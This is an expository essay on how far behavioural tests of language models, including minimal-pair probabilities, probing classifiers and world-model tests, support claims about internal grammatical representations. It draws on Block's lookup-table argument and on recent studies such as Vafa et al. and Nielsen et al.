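# What behavioural tests of language models can show about their internal representations

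## From a model's outputs to claims about what is inside it

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text. Large language models write fluent and almost always grammatical English, although nobody programmed the rules of English into them. Linguists and computer scientists study what these models have learned about grammar mostly by examining their outputs. They compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences, measure how freely it combines words, and test how it handles new words. From the results they often conclude that the network holds abstract categories such as noun, determiner or verb. This is a claim about the inside of the network, but often they have measured only its outputs. Whether the conclusion follows depends on exactly what they are claiming and on how a model gets from text to output.

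### From text to probabilities

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Common English words are mostly single tokens, but Millière (2024) notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* that OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". Given some text, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. In a hypothetical example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks one token from the distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

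Between the text and the distribution lies a neural network, in nearly all current models a transformer. The network first swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers that belongs to that token. A stack of layers then revises the list. In each layer an attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step does further computation at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the list that came in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, here with the two steps spelled out in words:

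h(layer n) = h(layer n − 1) + attention(layer n) + feed-forward(layer n)

The list h is the token's hidden state at that layer. GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model that grammar researchers still use a great deal, has twelve layers, so every token in a sentence passes through twelve successive hidden states. After the last layer the network rescales the final token's hidden state and multiplies it by a large matrix. This gives one score z for each entry in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

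p(token i) = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

where V is the size of the vocabulary. Since exp is always positive, no token ever gets a probability of exactly zero. The formula also has a consequence for anyone who studies outputs. The distribution depends on a single hidden state, the last one of the last token, and whatever the network computed earlier affects the output only by way of that one list of numbers.

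Training sets the values in the matrix and the layers, which start out useless. The model predicts the next token throughout a very large body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the values so that the error would be a little smaller next time. Nobody labels "walk" as a possible verb, so if anything like a verb category forms, it forms because it helps with prediction.

A whole sentence gets its probability by multiplication:

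P(w1 w2 … wn) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × … × P(wn | w1 … wn−1)

In the textbook example, "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. These products quickly become tiny as more words are added, so researchers usually add logarithms instead. The negative logarithm of a probability is called "surprisal".

Treating these numbers as measures of grammaticality would be a mistake. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that models give every string some probability, grammatical or not, and that this probability also depends on how likely people are to express the message. For example, people on Earth seldom write about several moons, and GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". Researchers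 usually address this by comparing minimal pairs, sentences that mean nearly the same and differ in one grammatical respect.

### Categories and single words

A grammatical category is a class of words or positions that a rule treats alike. In "She took a walk", the word "walk" is a noun: it follows "a", and an adjective could come before it. In "They walk to the station", it is a verb, and it would become "walked" in the past tense. The spelling is the same in both, so a lookup table with one part of speech per word could not tell them apart. In a language model, the token's starting vector is also the same, apart from any information about its position in the text. So if the network distinguishes the noun from the verb, the difference must come from the surrounding words, through attention, and can appear only in later hidden states.

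Some categories are much narrower than noun and verb. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, put "walk" in a class of motion verbs with "go" and "flee", and "give", "sell" and "grant" in a class of *to*-dative verbs, which describe handing something over. Verbs in both classes combine with "to", but one expects a place after "she walked to the" and a recipient after "she gave it to the". Knowing this about a whole class is category-level knowledge, which a learner can apply to a verb it has met only once or twice.

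Item-specific knowledge is what a learner knows about one word that does not follow from the word's category. English speakers take a walk but make a journey, and knowing that "walk" and "journey" are nouns does not tell a learner which verb to use with each. Languages have many such facts. In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) think people probably learn rules plus thousands of idiosyncratic constructions. Their example is "a beautiful five days in New York", which is grammatical even though "a days" is not.

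A competent speaker knows both general word classes and particular word sequences, and a good model presumably does too. It is hard to tell which kind of knowledge produced a given piece of behaviour. A model that predicts a place after "walked to the" may have something like a class of motion verbs, or its training text may have contained that phrase followed by "station", "door" and "park" often enough to produce the same prediction.

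### Five different claims

Suppose a model handles "walk" correctly as both a noun and a verb, and someone concludes that it "has the category noun". This conclusion could mean any of five things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The outputs follow a regularity | Probabilities or generated text for many sentences, with controls for word frequency, length and plausibility |
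| The regularity extends to new cases | The same measurements on words or combinations that the training text did not contain |
| The category is decodable | A classifier that recovers the category from hidden states, including those of words held back from its own training |
| The network uses the category | An intervention: a deliberate change to a hidden state that shifts the output as the category predicts |
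| The network stores the category apart from particular words | A component of the hidden state that marks the category in the same way for many words, new ones included, and that researchers can change without changing which word it is |

Behavioural tests can show that a model's outputs follow a regularity and, in principle, that the regularity extends to new cases. In practice, it is hard to be sure that a given phrase was not in the training data, because training datasets are vast and the makers of commercial models often keep theirs secret. One way round this is to test models on sentences that nobody would write. Millière describes a 2018 experiment in which Gulordava and colleagues tested whether networks make a verb agree with a distant subject. They replaced all the content words in their test sentences with random words of the same grammatical form, so the sentences were grammatical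 but meaningless. The networks' accuracy dropped only slightly. This makes it hard to explain their success by familiar word pairings, but it does not show what in the networks produced it.

To test whether a property is decodable, researchers have to examine the model's hidden states. They collect these states for thousands of words, label each word as a noun, verb and so on, and train a small classifier to predict the labels. If the classifier succeeds on new words, the hidden states probably contain the information, but the model may not use it. In work that Millière reviews, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's hidden states and measured how much its predictions suffered. Properties that were easy to decode did not always matter much to the predictions. To show that the model uses a property, researchers have to intervene in a similar way, for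 example by altering the hidden state of "walk" to look like a noun's and checking whether the predicted next words change to match.

Even a successful intervention does not show that a network has a single, general representation of the category. A network might mark "walk" as a noun with one pattern of numbers and "table" with an unrelated one. Interventions on each word would then succeed even though the network had no general noun marker. Something partly similar happens with singular and plural in BERT, a transformer from Google. Lasri and colleagues, whom Millière also discusses, found that BERT relies on encoded number to make verbs agree with their subjects, but that it encodes the number of nouns and the number of verbs in different subspaces (roughly, different directions within the hidden state) rather than in one common code.

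Published work does not always separate claims about a model's outputs from claims about what is inside it. Jian and Manning followed GPT-2 small through its training and recorded next-token distributions after phrases such as "Toby accordingly goes to the". These distributions differed between motion verbs and *to*-dative verbs before they differed between individual verbs within each class, and Jian and Manning conclude that GPT-2 learns such classes by "abstraction-first mechanisms". They measured only outputs, but a mechanism is internal to the model. A reply, *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026), argues that pure exemplar models, which store instances and keep no separate record of categories, can reproduce this order of learning. If that is right, the order is good evidence about how the model's behaviour develops but rather weak evidence about what the model stores.

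In machine learning, "representation" often means any internal state between input and output, and in that sense every network trivially has representations of everything it processes. A more useful working definition is that a representation is a state that carries information about something and that the system uses for that information. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) develops this definition into four conditions and illustrates it with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, and a person who navigates by it uses it for that information. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with it uses the map but not the information. The map also carries information about the ink at the printer's, but nobody uses that information to find their way, so the map does not represent the ink. By this standard, a classifier's success is not enough to establish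 a representation, because it shows that a state carries information but not that the model uses it.

### Competence and performance

Linguists faced the problem of inferring knowledge from behaviour long before language models existed. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Because real speech is full of false starts, changes of plan and memory lapses, performance reflects competence only imperfectly. Linguists must still infer competence from performance, as must children learning the language. Chomsky gives an example sentence whose subject is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". Hardly anyone can follow such a sentence at first hearing, yet the rules of English give it a meaning just as they do for easier sentences.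 He calls it low in acceptability, which is a matter of performance, but high in grammaticalness, which is a matter of competence.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to models, noting that passing or failing one test does not establish whether a model has a capacity, because the wording of the prompt or the way the text divides into tokens can affect the result. Hu and colleagues imagine a model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical". Even if it had learned as much about sentence structure as any other model, it would be unable to answer the question "Is this sentence grammatical?"

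The same thing happens in real experiments. Millière recounts how Lakretz and colleagues tested transformers on nested sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2, did almost perfectly on a shorter version but fell below chance once the sentence contained a three-word phrase like "near the cabinet". Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers have a fundamental limit in handling such sentences. But the human participants had received instructions, examples and feedback that the models had not. When Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a larger model from DeepMind, a few example sentences before each test item, it did better than the humans even on the hardest sentences. The original failure was therefore poor evidence that transformers lack the capacity.

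Chomsky insisted that a grammar describes a speaker's competence, meaning what the speaker knows, and leaves open how the speaker produces or understands sentences. Someone could therefore accept, from very good behavioural tests, that a language model is competent with nouns and still not know whether the network represents a noun category separately from individual nouns. Millière suggests that the closest thing in a model to a gap between competence and performance is a case where the network contains a mechanism for the right answer but a competing mechanism determines the output. Such a network would look incompetent if it were judged by its behaviour alone.

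### Two meanings of "probing"

Researchers use the word "probing" both broadly, for testing a model by experiment, and in a narrower technical sense, for decoding information from its internal activations. When Jian and Manning write that their experiments "probe" a model's learning biases, they mean that they examined its outputs. Millière's introduction also uses the broad sense when it speaks of probing models' sensitivity to syntax, but his later section on "probing studies" uses the technical one. Huang (2025), in *Model Analysis and Interpretability*, a Stanford lecture, lists probing under structural analysis, separately from behavioural analysis, and *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) contrasts benchmarks that rely on prompting with "internal probing techniques".

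Behavioural tests and probing classifiers support different claims. A behavioural test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including the probabilities it gives to words. A probing classifier is a small model that researchers train to predict a category from hidden states. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained values so that anyone can run them, from closed models, which outsiders can reach only through an app or a programming interface. Outside researchers can run only behavioural tests on a closed model, because they have no hidden states to train a classifier on.

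## Can two models behave alike and differ inside?

Researchers who can see only a closed model's outputs may be unable to settle what is inside it, however much they test it. The best-known argument for this view concerns an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981.

### Block's look-up machine

Block was attacking a view of intelligence inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. On this view, being conversationally intelligent just means being able to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. His argument goes as follows:

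1. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so many of them in an hour. The number of possible hour-long conversations is therefore enormous but finite.
2. In some of these conversations, everything one party types is sensible. A large team with enough time and money could in principle list them all.
3. A very simple program could use the list. When someone types sentence A, the program finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the person answers with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence, and so on.
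4. This program has a sensible reply to anything anyone types during the hour, so it is intelligent according to the view under attack.
5. But it obviously isn't intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, but this does not mean every internal difference matters. He also imagines Martians who talk and act just as people do but whose minds work quite differently, and thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

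Whether a system has a noun category is a much narrower question than whether it is intelligent, and for grammar the first four steps are enough. Suppose the team writes down what Block's Aunt Bertha would type in every possible hour-long conversation, and the machine looks up its replies in that list. The machine and Aunt Bertha then give the same replies for an hour, and both use "walk" correctly as a noun and as a verb. But nothing in the machine groups "walk" with "journey" or "table", because it contains only the list and a program for searching it.

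Most of the replies to Block concern step 5. Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour disqualifies it, whatever goes on inside, so the example supports a form of behaviourism. The machine's replies include no news from after the team finished its list, and they run out after an hour. Block thinks neither limit is decisive, since an intelligent castaway would also have no news and people cannot talk for ever either. This dispute is about why the machine is unintelligent, so it does not settle whether a system that passes a test of grammar has grammatical categories.

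McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that a table-lookup machine is obviously unintelligent. Programmers could start with a working computational model of a mind and apply automatic transformations that replace computation with storage, until only a table was left. Nobody would have thought up the replies in advance, and it might be right to attribute to the table whatever mental states the original program had. A similar table could come from a program with an explicit noun rule. The table's replies would follow the rule perfectly, but a programmer could no longer change every sentence that depends on the rule by editing it in one place.

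### Why real models are not tables

Block's machine could not exist in practice. He cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Even if only 10¹⁵ of them make sense, an hour-long test with a hundred sentences allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Block replies that he needs only a logically possible machine, because he is disputing a claim about what "intelligence" means. This is a good reply for his purposes, but it doesn't help explain the behaviour of an actual computer.

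Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out how long a conversation such a machine could sustain. If a conversation carries b bits of information per second, the number of possible conversations doubles b times every second, so a store of N bits lasts for about

t = log₂(N) / b

seconds. At 200 words a minute and five bits a word, b is about 17. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a unit far smaller than a proton), would last 37 seconds. If the machine's signals also need time to cross the store, the limit falls to 27 seconds. The argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* is that, because physics rules out such tables, passing a demanding test can still justify the conclusion that something is intelligent, even though passing does not logically guarantee it.

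The same reasoning applies to language models. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has about 70 billion adjustable values, far too few to store an entry for each of 10³⁰ sentences. If it handles arbitrary sentences of that length well, it must be treating many of them alike in some way. This is an inference to the best explanation, which compares the processes that might have produced a behaviour and accepts the one that explains it best. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. Perhaps the tutor reused questions and the student memorised the answers. If the student did well on everyone's tests, memorisation would be a much worse explanation.

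Yetman uses an inference of this kind to argue that language models have representations. He thinks that table look-up fails to explain their robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the circumstances, and that representations are the only viable alternative. He borrows the example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. A purely physical account would need a separate explanation for each route, whereas a representation of the feeder's position explains them all.

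The strength of an inference from behaviour to mechanism depends on which rival explanations have been considered. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) examine Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. But on a standard decision task, Da Pelo and colleagues got a comparable fit from other language models that had no such training and were only given information about how the task works. A good fit to human choices is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism. Grammar tests have a similar problem. A table with one entry per sentence would be too large for a model to store, but a model that passes the tests could still be an exemplar learner,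 which can store far fewer instances and handle new sentences by their similarity to the stored ones.

### What complete behaviour determines

A theorem from the 1950s by John Myhill and Anil Nerode shows how much a researcher could learn about one simple kind of system by knowing its output after every possible text. These systems, called deterministic finite automata, have a finite number of states. They move from one state to another as they read each word, then accept or reject the text.

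A tiny language might have the sentences "a dog barks", "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark", and the same sentences with "cat" and "cats". Only "barks" can follow "a dog" or "the cat", so these two beginnings share a state. "The dogs" needs a different state because only "bark" can follow it. If we group all the beginnings by what can follow them, we get the states of the smallest automaton for the language. One of these states amounts to "singular subject, verb still to come", which looks very much like a grammatical category.

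The language completely determines this sorting, and any automaton that accepts exactly these sentences must keep at least these states apart. A larger automaton could have separate states for "a dog", "the dog", "a cat" and "the cat", each with its own rule that "barks" comes next. It would have no single state for singular subjects, but it would accept the same sentences, so no behavioural test could distinguish it from the small one. Behavioural tests can therefore prove that a system keeps two phrases apart, but not that it uses the same state for both. They also can't show how the system physically implements its states, whether as wheels, numbers or entries in a table.

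Even the first kind of proof shows less about transformers than it seems to. When a transformer predicts the next token, it still has access to the vectors of all the earlier ones. Those vectors differ between "the dog" and "the dogs" from the start, whether or not the model has anything like a category of grammatical number.

### Legal turns on an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues turned the Myhill–Nerode idea into tests for trained models. Researchers had often checked whether a model's next move was legal, in a game for example, and taken a high score as evidence that it had learned the state of the game. Vafa and colleagues show how misleading this can be with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with space left is a legal move. On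 a board with 1,000 rows, a model that has no information about the board and always gives each column a probability of one seventh predicts legal moves in more than 99 per cent of states.

The remedy is to test longer continuations. In the compression test, researchers give the model two different sequences that lead to the same state and check whether it allows the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the two sequences lead to different states, and researchers check whether the model picks out the continuations that are valid after one sequence but not the other. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold, here 0.01.

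Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with noise added to imitate traffic, and one from random walks. Each state consisted of the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Current intersection decodable | Compression test | Distinction test (share of true differences found) |
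|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first model found the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips, yet it treated most pairs of routes to the same state as if they led to different states. A linear classifier could identify the current intersection from the model's last layer 91 per cent of the time, but the model's predictions did not use this information consistently.

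The compression test is harsh because a model fails on a whole pair of routes to the same state if it allows even one continuation after only one of them. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. When Vafa and colleagues replaced each turn with a random legal one 10 per cent of the time, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 8 per cent for the model trained on shortest routes. They also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Adding random errors to true routes at the same rate produced a much more accurate map, so occasional slips can't explain the result. Still, 97 per cent of the random-walk model's routes were valid even when half its turns were replaced at random, so it evidently didn't need a consistent set of states to be useful.

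Two models of the board game Othello showed a similar contrast. Both did well on the older tests, but the one trained on synthetic games passed the new tests while the one trained on championship games did badly. Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, and the best of the eight models scored 0.53. These models are now old, so their scores are poor evidence about current ones. In the seminar talk *Testing AI's Implicit World Models*, Vafa (2026) presented three computational definitions of an implicit world model, some from language theory and some behavioural.

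All of these tests except the classifier in the third column use only outputs. They show that some behavioural tests are much stronger than others, and that models with almost perfect next-token predictions can still have large differences that appear only several tokens later.

### Equal distributions and the last layer

Language models output probabilities, which contain far more information than a list of legal moves. If two models gave exactly the same next-token distribution after every text, their final hidden states would have to be closely related. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) present this result, which they credit to Roeder and others, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They then ask what happens when the distributions are only close.

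A language model turns a text x into a final hidden state f(x), and its output matrix contains a vector g(y) for each token y. Both are lists of M numbers. The score of y is their dot product (the lists multiplied entry by entry and summed), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Now pick a reference token y₀ and subtract its log probability from that of y. Softmax divides by the same total for both tokens, so the total cancels:

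log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

Suppose a second model, with vectors f* and g* of the same length, has the same distributions. The left-hand side is then the same for both models, and so the right-hand sides must be equal too. Choose M tokens and put their difference vectors g(y) − g(y₀) into the columns of a matrix L, and do the same for L*. This gives Lᵀf(x) = L*ᵀf*(x) for every text x. If L has an inverse, it follows that

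f(x) = A f*(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L*ᵀ

The matrix A is the same for every text. One model's final states are therefore a linear transformation of the other's.

The proof relies on a "diversity condition" with two parts. First, there must be M tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. This makes L invertible. Second, there must be M texts whose final states, measured from a reference text, are also linearly independent, which makes A invertible. Nielsen and colleagues think language models satisfy the condition easily, because they have many more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and the final states of even its largest version have only 1,600 dimensions.

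If an invertible linear map A relates the last layers of two models, linear classifiers can decode the same properties from both. Suppose a classifier labels a word as a noun when w · f(x) is above some threshold. Since f(x) = A f*(x), the score w · f(x) equals (Aᵀw) · f*(x), so a classifier with weights Aᵀw and the same threshold gives exactly the same answers for the second model.

The equations above also imply that w · f(x) is a weighted sum of M differences between log probabilities. A linear probing classifier on the last layer can therefore recover only what a linear classifier could recover from the next-token log probabilities, provided the second classifier has all of them with enough precision.

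Two models with identical behaviour can differ in the lengths of their final states and the angles between them. The map A can stretch and shear the space without changing any probability, as long as the output vectors change to compensate. For example, it can turn two states at right angles into two states at 45 degrees. So if the final states of nouns point in similar directions in one network, they might not in another network with identical behaviour.

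The theorem also doesn't apply to earlier layers, and Nielsen and colleagues say that extending it to them is an open problem. The proof places no limits on how a model computes f(x), so even a lookup table in the style of Block's machine that stored f(x) for every text would meet its conditions.

### Nearly equal distributions

Separately trained models never have exactly equal distributions, so in practice researchers need to know whether nearly equal distributions give nearly equivalent final states. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given text it is the sum, over all tokens, of

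p(y | x) × log( p(y | x) / p*(y | x) )

and researchers average this over texts. It is zero only when the distributions are the same. Nielsen and colleagues prove that however small a divergence one demands, there are pairs of models that achieve it although no linear map relates their final states.

Their construction is easiest to see in two dimensions, with a vocabulary of four words. In the first model, the output vector for "station" points east, "park" north, "teacher" west and "nurse" south, and each vector has length ρ. A text that calls for "station" has a final state one unit east of the origin, and likewise for the other words. The word the text calls for then has a score of ρ, the two words at right angles to it have 0, and the opposite word has −ρ. The second model is the same except that "park" points west and "teacher" points north, and the final states that go with them move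 too.

Both models give the right word the same probability, which is 0.91 when ρ is 3 and 0.9999 when ρ is 10. They differ only in how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong words. As ρ grows, the wrong words' probabilities shrink towards zero, and the KL divergence falls from 0.13 to 0.0005, but the final states do not change. No linear map can turn one model's final states into the other's, because linear maps keep opposite points opposite, and "station" and "teacher" are opposite in the first model but at right angles in the second.

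The two models behave almost identically, but a linear classifier can decode the category, place or person, in only the first. In that model the two places are east and north and the two people are west and south, so a straight line separates places from people. In the second model the places are east and west and the people are north and south, so no straight line separates them.

In their own simulation, Nielsen and colleagues increased ρ from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a standard measure of how well linear maps can align the two sets of states stayed at or below 0.001, where 1 is perfect alignment. But the theorem shows only that such pairs exist, and the construction needs models that are almost certain of the next word, whereas most text leaves several words open. Nielsen and colleagues point out, however, that often only a few tokens are plausible, and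 that how a model ranks the many thousands of others barely affects the KL divergence.

A stricter measure detects this difference. With ρ at 10, after a text that calls for "station", the first model gives "park" a probability of about 0.00005 and the second about 0.000000002. Both probabilities contribute almost nothing to the KL divergence, but their logarithms are far apart. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on how much such differences in log probability vary across texts and across tokens, after rescaling, and take the worst case. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the models' representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 0 means that a rotation and some rescaling align the representations perfectly. The guarantee is rather weak for large models because it is informative only when ε is below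 1/(2M), which is about 0.00065 for GPT-2 small, with its 768 dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues expect that a tighter bound is possible.

They also looked for dissimilar representations in trained networks. They trained image classifiers with only two dimensions in the last layer on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one training run the cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses, much like the swapped words above. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their alignment score was only 0.55. However, their KL divergence was about 1.1, so the networks performed similarly but their distributions were not nearly equal.

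A second experiment was more encouraging for inferring representations from behaviour. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks to classify points on a plane, with twenty random starts for each setting, and kept the networks with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Wider networks, with up to 256 units per layer, were closer to each other on the strict distance and had more similar representations. Large language models may also resemble each other more than the theorem requires, but these networks were tiny and the task was artificial.

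### Two ways to add

Two models whose final layers agree may still differ in the computation before them. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues trained small networks on clock arithmetic, where, for instance, 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. They found two different algorithms in networks that had learned the task. Both algorithms place each number on a circle, so that it corresponds to an angle.

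In the "clock" algorithm, the network adds the two angles, which it can do by multiplying coordinates:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The "pizza" algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two points. This midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the combined angle, (α + β)/2. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on.

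Someone who recorded only the answers could not tell the two algorithms apart, but the scores behind the answers differ. When the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the pizza algorithm produces a weak signal for the right answer, whereas the clock algorithm's signal does not depend on how far apart the numbers are. In this case, a behavioural test that includes the scores can detect the internal difference, but only if researchers already know which algorithms to look for. McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the two are versions of one more abstract algorithm, so whether these networks count as different inside depends partly on how much detail the description includes.

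## Minimal pairs: what a preference between two sentences shows

Most claims about what language models know about grammar rest on a simple comparison. Researchers take a minimal pair of sentences, one acceptable and one not, compute the probability that a model gives to each, and count the model as correct if the acceptable sentence gets the higher one. They often call the result the model's "preference", but the word means only that one probability is higher than the other.

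### Scoring a pair

One such pair is "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" and "The key to the cabinets are rusty". GPT-2 gives the grammatical sentence about 3.25 times the probability of the other, as Futrell (2026) reports in *What can language models tell us about language?*. The score for the pair is

log P(grammatical) − log P(ungrammatical) = log 3.25 ≈ 1.2

and any score above zero counts as correct. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a score above zero, so random choices would give 50 per cent. A test called *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) also records the score itself, under the name "certainty". This is useful because accuracy treats a ratio of 1.01 and a ratio of a million alike.

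Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg did the pioneering study in 2016. Millière recounts that they fed Wikipedia sentences to an LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every word. They compared only the probabilities it gave the singular and plural forms of the verb. The hard sentences had an "attractor", a noun of the wrong number between the subject and its verb. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a learner that matches the verb to the nearest noun will choose "is". The LSTM chose the wrong verb only 6.78 per cent of the time overall, but it did much worse than chance on sentences with four attractors, as one would expect if it mostly followed nearby nouns. BERT later did almost perfectly on the same task, even with several attractors.

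The Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, or BLiMP, followed in 2020. Warstadt and colleagues used templates to generate 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs, covering 12 areas of grammar. GPT-2 scored 81.5 per cent, compared with an estimated 88.6 per cent for an individual person. Researchers have since built similar tests for more than a hundred languages, though these tests are often narrow. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* covers 101 languages but tests only subject–verb agreement, which current models handle well, according to *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026).

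People score well below 100 per cent on BLiMP, and the pairs themselves may be partly responsible. Templates sometimes produce pairs whose labels native speakers disagree with, so test makers usually ask people to check them. Using language models as judges would cost less, but *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports that this makes the tests easier for the models being evaluated.

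### Messages and errors

Why should a higher probability have anything to do with grammar? Hu and colleagues answer with a simple theory of how text comes about. A writer has a message m in mind and either expresses it grammatically (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then a sum over all messages and both values of g:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

They assume that each message has exactly one grammatical expression. They also assume that errors have a small probability ε, that every further error is equally unlikely, and that a writer could make any of K different errors at each step. A message therefore contributes roughly

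(1 − ε) × (ε/K)^d × P(m)

to a string that is d errors away from the message's grammatical expression.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the eight strings that combine "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Only three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". Suppose that one sentence in a hundred contains an error, that K is 3, and that people write about the moon emerging 1,000 times as often as about several moons emerging. Each error then divides the probability by 300. If we set the probability of "The moons emerge" to 1, "The moon emerges" gets about 1,000. "The moon emerge" is one error away from "The moon emerges", so it gets about 3.3.

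With these invented numbers, the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" is about three times as probable as the grammatical "The moons emerge". GPT-2 ranks the two sentences the same way, so its apparent mistake is what the theory predicts for a model that has learned how people write about moons. If we instead compare "The moon emerge" with "The moons emerge" replaced by "The moon emerges", which expresses the message the writer probably had in mind, the grammatical sentence is about 300 times as probable. That ratio is K/ε, and it doesn't depend on how often people write about moons, because P(m) is the same for both sentences and cancels.

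A one-letter difference is therefore not enough to make a fair pair. Hu and colleagues' definition also requires the ungrammatical sentence to be a likely slip for the same message, so it is slightly awkward that they count "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" among the seven minimal pairs in their set of eight strings. The cabinet sentences have a milder version of this problem, since someone who writes "The key to the cabinets are rusty" may have meant one key or several.

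The theory applies to any probabilistic model that has learned a reasonably accurate distribution over strings. It is therefore a good justification for the test, but it gives little information about the model's internal representations, because an exemplar learner with accurate enough probabilities would satisfy it as well as a learner with explicit rules.

### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues tested three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B for the English pairs, and Chinese versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B for the Chinese pairs.

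If message and grammar both affect probability, the two members of a pair should have correlated log probabilities, because they share a message. Hu and colleagues found strong correlations in both languages. As they expected, the correlations were generally weaker for pairs whose meanings were further apart, as estimated by a separate network that turns sentences into vectors. These results support the account but do little to distinguish it from others, because two sentences that share all their words but one would have correlated probabilities under almost any theory, including one based only on word frequency.

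The theory also predicts that differences in log probability will match differences in human acceptability judgements, and that this match will weaken as the two sentences in a pair grow further apart in meaning. People had rated English sentences from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and Chinese sentences from a syntax textbook, one at a time, on a seven-point scale. In both languages, pairs with a larger difference in ratings generally had a larger difference in log probability, but the match weakened with distance in meaning only in English. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs may have varied too little in meaning, that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect slightly different factors, or that the network that measured meaning may have been worse in Chinese. The Chinese set also had only 213 items, against 1,883 in English, so the Chinese result is weak evidence against the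 theory, but the support for this second prediction comes from English alone.

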